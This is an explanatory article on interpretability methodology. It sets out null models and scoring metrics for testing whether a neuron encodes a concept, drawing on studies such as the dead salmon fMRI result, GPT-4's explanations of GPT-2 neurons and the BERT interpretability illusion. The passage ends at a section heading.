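# Null Models for Testing Whether a Neuron Encodes a Concept

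## What it means for a neuron to encode a concept, and what a null model tests

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate values. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these values, called its activation. Researchers have long looked for neurons whose activations rise for something a person can name, and they have reported neurons for cats' faces and for the sentiment of a text. They usually say that such a neuron "encodes" the concept. Much of the evidence for these claims could also appear if the claims were false. A null model describes one way this could happen, precisely enough that a researcher can compare it with the neuron's actual activations.

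### Units, activations and a small example

Quantities other than a single neuron's activation might also encode a concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any single number inside a network that might have its own meaning. This includes a channel of an image network (one filter applied at every position of the image) and a direction, which is a weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron minus 0.6 times another.

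Directions matter because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active in largely unrelated contexts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way this can happen. If two neurons each store one feature and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. No information is lost, and rotating back would restore one feature per neuron. Networks may also hold more features than a layer has neurons, in which case some of the directions must overlap.

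A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds directions without anyone naming them in advance. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and its decoder reconstructs an approximation of the original activations from that list. Training adjusts both to keep the reconstruction error small. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and latents count as units too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with about 131,000 latents for each layer of the language model Gemma 2 9b.

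To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs the network on a probing dataset and records the unit's activation for every input. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy dataset of six pictures. The activations below are invented for those pictures, and the unit counts as active when its activation is above 1.

| Picture | Activation | Active? | Dog? | Pet? | Animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
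| dog | 4.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cat | 3.2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| dog | 3.7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| bear | 0.3 | no | no | no | yes |
| monkey | 0.0 | no | no | no | yes |
| flamingo | 0.1 | no | no | no | yes |

Several scores compare the "active" column with the column for a concept. Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit. Some papers swap these two names. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. "Dog" gets a recall of 0.67, a precision of 1 and an IoU of 0.67; "animal" gets 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Only "pet" gets 1 on all three. Because "pet" ties with the broader "animal" on recall and with the narrower "dog" on precision, neither of those scores is enough on its own to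 pick out "pet".

### Five claims behind one sentence

Suppose somebody now announces that this unit encodes "pet". They could mean any of the following:

1. The unit is active when a pet is present.
2. The unit is active only when a pet is present.
3. The activation depends on the pet, and not on something that tends to accompany pets.
4. The network uses the unit to handle pets.
5. Training produced the unit's response to pets.

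Recall measures how often the unit is active when a pet is present, and precision measures how often a pet is present when the unit is active. Neither can distinguish "pet" from another concept that coincides with it in every picture. If all three pets were sitting indoors and the three other animals were standing outdoors, a column for "indoors" would be identical to the column for "pet", and any score computed from this table would be the same for both. To tell the two concepts apart, the researcher would need new pictures, such as an empty living room and a dog in a field.

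Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish a concept that a model encodes from one that it uses, and test for use by swapping activations. Suppose a neuron has the explanation "years", and the language model correctly completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation with the value it had for another year. If the neuron carries the year through to the output, the answer should change to match. Huang and colleagues tested some of the highest-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the explained concepts through to the output.

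Neuroscientists are familiar with the same gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object.

The five claims form a loose ladder, in which a higher claim does not always imply the lower ones. A network can use a unit for pets that is also active for other things, and a unit in an untrained network might happen to be active on exactly the three pets. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on six levels, also warn that their levels are not a chain of logical implications. Still, evidence that two things go together does not justify a claim about what happens when somebody changes one of them, a rule that *Causality is Key for Interpretability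 Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes from the theory of causal inference.

### Why each claim needs its own null model

A deflationary explanation accounts for a unit's behaviour more simply than the claimed concept does. For example, the unit might respond to indoor scenes or to brown fur, or it might have matched the labels by luck. The explanation becomes a null model once someone works out what evidence to expect if it were true.

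The unit is active on three of the six pictures, and there are 20 ways to choose three pictures out of six. Exactly one of those choices is the set of pets, so a unit that picked its three pictures at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect IoU for "pet". A researcher who searched 1,000 such units should therefore expect about 50 perfect pet units from luck alone.

Luck is the wrong comparison for most of the other claims:

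| Claim | How the evidence could arise if the claim were false | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Active when the concept is present | The unit is active on a large share of all inputs, or matched by luck | The same activations with shuffled labels |
| Active only then | The researcher looked mainly at inputs that suit the concept | A broad sample of inputs that lack it |
| Depends on the concept | A colour, word or setting accompanies the concept | Matched controls, which keep those surface properties and drop the concept |
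| The network uses it | Nothing later in the network depends on the activation, or any disturbance of that size does similar damage | The same intervention on other units |
| Training produced it | The architecture and the inputs are enough to give the response | The same analysis on an untrained or randomized network |

The indoor unit could be mistaken for a pet unit if researchers choose the wrong test. It easily beats shuffled labels, because indoor scenes and pets occur together in the dataset. It may well be missing from an untrained network, since training can produce units that respond to rooms as readily as units that respond to dogs. Removing it may even reduce the network's accuracy on pets, if the network uses sofas to help identify cats. The unit could pass all three tests without encoding pets, and only the matched controls would reveal this.

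Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that research on neural networks needs comparisons of this kind. They complained that work on single neurons relied on attractive pictures and intuition, and seldom stated what the null and alternative outcomes would be. By their own account, Sundararajan and colleagues, among others, had pointed out by 2017 that many studies of saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input mattered to a network's decision) had no baseline, and in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues had rerun such methods on networks with reinitialized weights. As an example, Leavitt and Morcos rewrote one hypothesis until it could be falsified. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" can't be falsified, because nobody knows what "foundation" rules out. A testable version predicts that selective neurons should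 exist, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many would exist by chance.

Their strong version makes two competing predictions. If networks depend on selective single neurons, then removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. If networks rely more on directions, then silencing a curve direction should lower that accuracy more than removing the individual curve neurons.

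### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of a missing null model comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and measures a signal related to blood oxygen in each. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, first presented in 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead 18-inch salmon in the scanner. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, in twelve blocks with rests between them, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling.

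A standard analysis tested whether each voxel's signal was higher during the photographs than during the rests, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and a requirement that at least three voxels lie together. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity passed, as did a smaller one in its spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so noise alone would make about 130 of them pass the p < 0.001 threshold. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the test with two standard corrections for the number of comparisons. No voxels passed, even when they relaxed the corrected thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25. Every major software package already included the corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had not used them.

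Like the salmon study, research on neural networks searches a huge number of candidates for the ones that seem to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is the language model BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some summaries of the model's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations.

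The analogy is limited because the salmon's voxels contained no information about the photographs, so a second scan would presumably have lit up different ones. A network with random weights still processes its input, and its activations carry information about the words or pixels that went in. A random unit's correlation with a concept can therefore be strong, recur on fresh data and survive any correction for multiple comparisons. This is why the paper treats effects that beat chance but not a randomized network as the harder cases.

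Another error is to choose voxels because they correlate with something and then report that same correlation as a finding. Bennett and colleagues noted that their salmon example does not illustrate this error. The equivalent here is to choose a unit for its response to a set of dog pictures and then report its selectivity on those same pictures.

In other respects, network researchers have a much easier job, because they can rerun any input, overwrite any activation and build as many null networks as they like.

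### How automated interpretability scoring works

With hundreds of thousands of units to explain, researchers have handed much of the reading to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI, with GPT-4 as the reader. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version with all the numbers filled in:

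1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of 50,000 lines of web text. Record the unit's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, activations included, and ask for a short explanation of when the unit is active.
3. Give a language model the explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random, but not the activations. Have it predict the activation on each token. This step is called simulation.
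4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation is Pearson's. With $a_i$ for the actual activation on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages over all tokens, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Say the explanation is "American football positions" and the fragment is "the tight end caught it". If the actual activations are 0, 7, 9, 1, 0 and the model predicts 0, 10, 10, 0, 0, then the correlation r is 0.98. A prediction unrelated to the activations would score around 0.

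Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed less demanding variants that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and picks out those that should activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model classifies whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

The benchmark SAEBench uses a form of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it uses separate excerpts for writing and scoring an explanation, and the score is plain accuracy on 14 excerpts, ten of them random. If a latent is inactive on those ten, a scorer that selected no excerpts would still get 10 out of 14, or 0.71, so zero is the wrong baseline for reading the score.

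A high-scoring explanation can still mispredict when a neuron activates. OpenAI's announcement of the original work reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, of which more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 and the vast majority scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 explanations scoring at least 0.8 and tested a random 300 of them on new sentences. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the cases that fitted their explanations, and only half of the cases that activated the neurons fitted the explanations.

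They also show how a flawed explanation can get a perfect score. An explanation might be "the years 2000 and 2001" when the neuron is active only on 2000. The fragments with high activations will all contain 2000, and a handful of random fragments will almost never contain 2001, so the test is very unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Their null model paired explanations with neurons at random. On F1, an average of precision and recall, real pairs scored 0.56 and random pairs scored 0.00. The gap shrank when they fitted a weighted sum of sixteen neurons to each explanation. Sixteen neurons with similar explanations then scored 0.73, and sixteen random neurons scored 0.69.

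The scoring procedure itself can also produce a good result. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of explained latents. The code that built the test items marked an average of 3.6 tokens on inactive excerpts and 1.9 on active ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number on the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

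Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule of this kind on the same items and the score for a shuffled explanation does not. One scoring model met this standard against position rules on excerpts that Chen cut at random places in the text. The average correlation was 0.331 for the real explanation and 0.013 for a shuffled one.

Comparisons between scores need similar care. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random draw of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on one small language model, while the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%.

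## Checking an explanation read from the inputs that activate a neuron most

The usual way to explain a neuron is to sort the inputs of a probing dataset by the neuron's activation and look at the top of the list. If the top ten or twenty inputs all show dogs, the researcher labels the neuron "dog". Many automated methods use a model to do the same. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the captioning method MILAN uses a neuron's top 15 images, and that CLIP-Dissect, which picks a label with the help of a model trained on captioned pictures, uses the top 100.

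A researcher who explains a neuron using only the inputs that activate it most misses the inputs that activate it moderately or not at all, as well as any inputs that aren't in the dataset.

### How much lies below the top

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's influence the top images account for. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and set each of its channels to zero, one at a time. For each of 50,000 test images they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are). They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting from the images with the highest activations. Averaged over all channels, the result was:

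| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images matters eight or nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for almost none of the total. The measure adds up both helpful and harmful changes, so some of the total may come from small disturbances that no explanation could describe. The result is a reason to examine lower-ranked images, but it doesn't show that there is anything meaningful to find in them.

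A neuron can respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 in the same layers responds to birds over most of its range, with different types of bird at different levels. Someone who looked only at the images that activate each neuron most would get neuron 140 roughly right but miss neuron 136's response to dog-like animals.

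### The illusion in BERT

The choice of dataset can matter even more. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the language model BERT. Its last layer represents a whole sentence with 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. Neuron 221 in layer 12 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
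|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The model was the same each time. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron encoded questions about songs.

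To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 sentences of general Wikipedia text and asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set taken from a single dataset. A set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

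| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The random sentences are a null model that tests whether people will find a pattern in anything. Annotators found patterns far more often in the neurons' top sentences than in the random ones, so most of the patterns really were in the sentences. But the patterns changed from one dataset to the next, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. A real pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence about what the neuron encodes in general, and random directions produced such patterns just as often. The samples were small. Only five to eight of the neurons' sentence sets came from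 each dataset, and both annotators found a pattern in just half of the sets from the novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes:

- **The datasets are narrow.** A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which of the four datasets a sentence came from, with high accuracy. Each dataset fills its own region of the space of possible activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to another.
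- **Similar sentences sit close together.** If a sentence about physics happens to lie furthest along some direction, its neighbours probably lie nearly as far along it, and they are about physics too. The top ten then share a topic that belongs to the neighbourhood and has nothing to do with the direction.
- **Annotators imagine some patterns.** The number of patterns found per set ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

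To test the second cause, they compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for units with a pattern (0.026 on average) than for units without one (0.010), and the difference was statistically significant. But both values are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion this clustering causes. They also checked whether a few odd sentences caused the illusion. Among the Quora questions, the most unusual 1% took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, but the illusion persisted without them, and even without the most unusual 10%.

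Even so, the activations of BERT's neurons are related to individual words more often than chance would predict. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words appeared in each group. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across all five groups for about 1.7% of the pairs of neuron and word. In single datasets, it did so for 23% to 30% of pairs. The trend was steady in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about one pair in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent.

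Some directions track something consistent, but the top ten sentences are a bad place to look for it. The words with the steadiest trends included "can", "is" and "she", which few people would pick out as the theme of ten sentences. For neuron 275, the word "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation rose, and someone reading only the top sentences could hardly notice that a word was missing.

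### Would a more varied corpus help?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argued in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their work may escape the illusion for two reasons. First, they studied only "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match the model's representation of one token, so that high activation pushes the model towards predicting that token. They expected such a neuron to behave consistently in any context. Second, they drew their prompts from The Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other text. Each set of top prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile, and most came from three to five.

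The choice of neurons is the stronger reason. Before looking at any text, a researcher can predict from the weights which token each of these neurons should promote, so the top examples test that prediction. The argument doesn't apply to other neurons.

Even when inputs come from several datasets, a neuron's top activations can all come from one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ten highest activations of BERT neurons in one dataset with their ten highest in another, and the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, pooling the datasets would have produced a top ten drawn entirely from one of them. Neo and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. For instance, if a neuron reaches its maximum only in ordinary prose, all its top prompts could come from one part of The Pile. They didn't study activations below the top or repeat the analysis on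 separate corpora, so their reply remains an untested argument.

### Why top examples cannot separate "pet" from "animal"

Even with an ideal dataset, the top examples provide only part of the evidence needed to check an explanation. For example, the toy neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the three active pictures will agree that "pet" describes them all, but will agree just as readily to "animal". The rater would need to see the inactive pictures to have evidence against "animal".

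Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that contain the concept, with bars for the number of inputs in a set. The common scores are then:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|}$$

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|}$$

The share of top pictures that fit the explanation, $|A\cap C|/|A|$, is its recall. $F_1$ ranks explanations in the same order as IoU because it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

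All four scores require a cutoff between "active" and "inactive", but correlation doesn't. Its formula is the same as in automated scoring, with the concept label (1 or 0) in place of the predicted activation.

For the toy neuron, the scores come out as follows:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
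| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

The correlation for "animal" is undefined because every picture in the dataset shows an animal, so the label never varies. Testing whether a neuron responds to animals requires some pictures without them.

### An older dispute about "object detectors"

Disagreement about scores has already led researchers to opposite conclusions about the same kinds of network. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that most activated a unit and asked people what they had in common. If more than 75% showed the same thing, such as a lamp, they called the unit an object detector, and they reported many. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues used a different measure, called class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). It compares a unit's mean activation on one class of images, $\mu_A$, with its mean on all the others, $\mu_{\neg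 A}$:

$$\text{CCMAS}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

They too found many highly selective units, but those units weren't especially important to the network's performance.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these measures in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran AlexNet, an early image classifier, on about 1.3 million photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. They approximated Zhou and colleagues' score by the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to one class. They called this score precision, though it is recall under the definitions above. They also computed two standard signal-detection measures, the hit rate (the share of a class's images that activate the unit) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images that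 do).

The top-60 score and CCMAS both made units look far more selective than they were. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Units that other researchers had described as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had the same problems.

A unit can score highly even if it responds to few images of a class. AlexNet's 1,000 classes had about 720 correctly classified images each. If all of a unit's top 60 images show lamps, its top-60 score is perfect, but those images are only 8% of the lamps. A unit would have a CCMAS of 0.82 if its activation were 10 on a tenth of the lamps, 1 on a tenth of all other images, and 0 on the rest, because its mean would be 1 on lamps and 0.1 elsewhere. With a high cutoff, this unit would miss 90% of the lamps. Lowering the cutoff to just below 1 would add about 72,000 false alarms without detecting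 any more lamps.

Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but this depends on which categories count as objects. They compared AlexNet's units with its 1,000 output classes, many of which are individual dog breeds. A unit that responded to every dog would look like a poor beagle detector because it would also respond to poodles. Their result therefore supports a criticism of the two measures more strongly than it supports a conclusion about what the units encode.

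### Testing the scores with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test. Their framework, NeuronEval, reduces an evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the neuron's activations and the other records whether the concept is present. A score is a function of the two lists, whether the concept labels come from a dataset, paid raters or a language model. They found that 19 published studies fit this description, and they compared 18 scores.

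Each score had to pass two sanity checks. Both begin with the best available concept for a neuron and make it worse in a known way:

- **Missing Labels:** remove each positive label with probability one half, as if the explanation said "dog" when the neuron responds to all pets.
- **Extra Labels:** give positive labels to random other inputs until there are about twice as many, as if the explanation said "animal".

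A useful score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often it fell by more than 0.001, after rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1. They tested real neurons in vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the test.

Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without the step of subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cutoff varies. The others fell into these groups:

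| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Failed on missing labels | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed on extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with half the inputs taken from the top |
| Failed on both | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation, Spearman correlation with half the inputs taken from the top |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (a score based on mutual information), inverse AUPRC |

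AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept label than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The "inverse" scores swap the roles of neuron and concept. Mean activation difference is the numerator of CCMAS, $\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}$.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, 100 of them show a lighthouse, and a neuron has an activation of 1 on exactly those 100 and 0 elsewhere. Wrongly labeling 100 other images as lighthouses leaves recall at 1. Accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and label agree, falls only to 0.998, because 49,900 images still match, and AUC falls only to 0.999. IoU, however, drops to 0.50, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71. Removing half the correct labels instead would leave precision at 1 and lower the mean activation difference only to 0.999.

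When a concept covers more than about 10% of the inputs, every score except recall changes when extra labels are added. Few concepts are that common, and sparse autoencoders are trained so that their latents are rarely active.

The same example shows the problem with drawing half the inputs from those that activate the neuron most, as the original automated interpretability score does. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. In the lighthouse dataset, the first 25 would all be lighthouses. The wrong labels cover 0.2% of the images, so there is about a 95% chance that none of the 25 random images has a wrong label, in which case the correlation would remain 1. Across real neurons, adding labels lowered ordinary correlation in 99.9% of cases, but lowered the top-and-random version in only 60.3%.

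These tests add and delete labels at random, while real mistakes are more systematic, such as writing "animal" for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they took the extra labels from real broader categories.

They also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew. Each neuron in a classifier's final layer stands for one class, so its correct explanation is the name of that class. They scored every neuron-explanation pair and measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

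| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
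| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

Correlation did best, probably because it uses the whole range of activations and needs no cutoff. Cosine similarity came close, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, which makes it risky for neurons whose activations never quite reach zero. Precision nearly matched IoU even though it fails a sanity check, so the two kinds of test don't agree completely. Final-layer neurons are also an easy case because training forces them to match their labels, while a hidden neuron may have no correct explanation.

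### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues checked real explanations for both kinds of mistake, using two sets of test sentences for each of their 300 high-scoring explanations. To test whether a neuron was active whenever its explanation applied, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. To test whether the neuron was active only when the explanation applied, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation.

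The tests found both kinds of error. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, supposedly for colour words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

GPT-4's own scores did not predict which of the 300 explanations had a higher F1 (the correlation was -0.1), but all 300 had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range can hide a correlation. The results for the null model of random pairings also depended on how the experimenters interpreted a neuron's activations. When they counted any activation above zero as active, random pairs had an F1 of 0.00 and real pairs had 0.56. When they instead fitted a weight and a cutoff to each neuron, the F1 of random pairs rose to 0.29, while that of real pairs rose only to 0.60.

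There are two reasons to read the results less harshly. First, counting every activation above zero gives a faint response the same weight as a strong one, but GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest responses. Second, many of the explanations are too vague to mark right or wrong. More than 30% of explanations in the original dataset contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say which foods "pizza and related food items" includes. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, but they doubted that ordinary language was the right medium for such explanations.

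Huang and colleagues also tested explanations by swapping activations between prompts, which they call the intervention mode. Because single neurons might have little effect, they grouped neurons by broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations. These groups covered about 80,000 explanations. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depend on the concept, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. For example, if the chosen neurons encode the country, replacing their activations on a prompt about another country with those from a prompt about Canada should make the model answer "Ottawa".

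They chose between 1% and 100% of a layer's neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the concept, at random, or by how well each neuron's activation tracked the concept's words in the test prompts. The neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They beat random ones only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than the neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect.

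That last comparison shows that the experiment could have produced a positive result. Without it, GPT-4's choices might have failed only because overwriting neurons never has much effect. But the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer. An explanation could accurately describe a neuron's activations and still fail such a test if many other neurons carry the same information.

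### Checking the whole range, on several datasets, with near misses

Labeling every input and computing the correlation would remedy the first blind spot, but it is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having people label 50,000 images for one explanation of one neuron would cost about $600. People also make mistakes. Raters on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk answered wrongly about 23% of the time. An earlier version of the same work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), had estimated 13% from five neurons with unambiguous concepts. At a 23% error rate, a single rater labeling the lighthouse dataset would correctly mark 77 of the 100 lighthouses and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images.

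*Beyond Top Activations* reduces the cost by choosing images unevenly and then correcting for it. An image is more likely to be chosen if it is expected to contribute a lot to the correlation, based on the neuron's activation and an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. One choice in five is uniformly random instead. Each chosen image is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked, so an image with 20 times the usual chance gets a twentieth of the usual weight. Taking many inputs from the top does no harm in itself, but the top-and-random method lacks this correction, so those inputs count for half of its result.

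The study accounts for raters' mistakes by using Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose a concept has a 5% chance of being in an image, and two of three raters say it is there. A majority vote would count it as present. But if each rater is wrong 23% of the time, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is present at only 15%.

Together the two techniques cut the cost about fortyfold, to $2.16 per explanation. The researchers then compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method's explanations correlated at only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Two recent methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' reliance on the images that activate a neuron most, which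 made their descriptions too specific.

Oikarinen and Weng's own method, which fits its explanations to the whole range of activations, scored highest. The comparison was not quite neutral, because SigLIP supplied both the labels for those explanations and the starting probabilities for combining the raters' answers. This overlap is less likely to explain the low scores, since any effect it had should have raised the winner's score.

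Scoring the explanation of neuron 221 across the whole range of one dataset would still have missed the problem, because "Questions about what a song means" might predict the neuron's activations on Quora quite well. To catch the mistake, a researcher has to score the explanation on the Wikipedia passages and the novels too, and read the top examples from each dataset separately, because a pooled list may come from only one. If the pattern changes between datasets, the explanation should name the dataset, as in "responds to questions about songs among Quora questions." Oikarinen and colleagues add that the inputs used to score an explanation should not overlap with those used to write it.

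Random inputs are also weak evidence against a slightly wrong explanation. Most random photographs show neither pets nor wild animals, so they do little to separate "pet" from "animal". Pictures of wolves, bears and monkeys separate them much better, because the two explanations make opposite predictions about them. The test needs borderline cases both inside and outside the proposed concept. For "pet", the researcher would add wild animals to check that the neuron stays inactive, and less typical pets, such as rabbits and parrots, to check that it activates. The neuron for days of the week failed on this kind of input, a Thursday, which a random sample of text would seldom have included.

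## Checking an explanation read from a synthetic feature visualization

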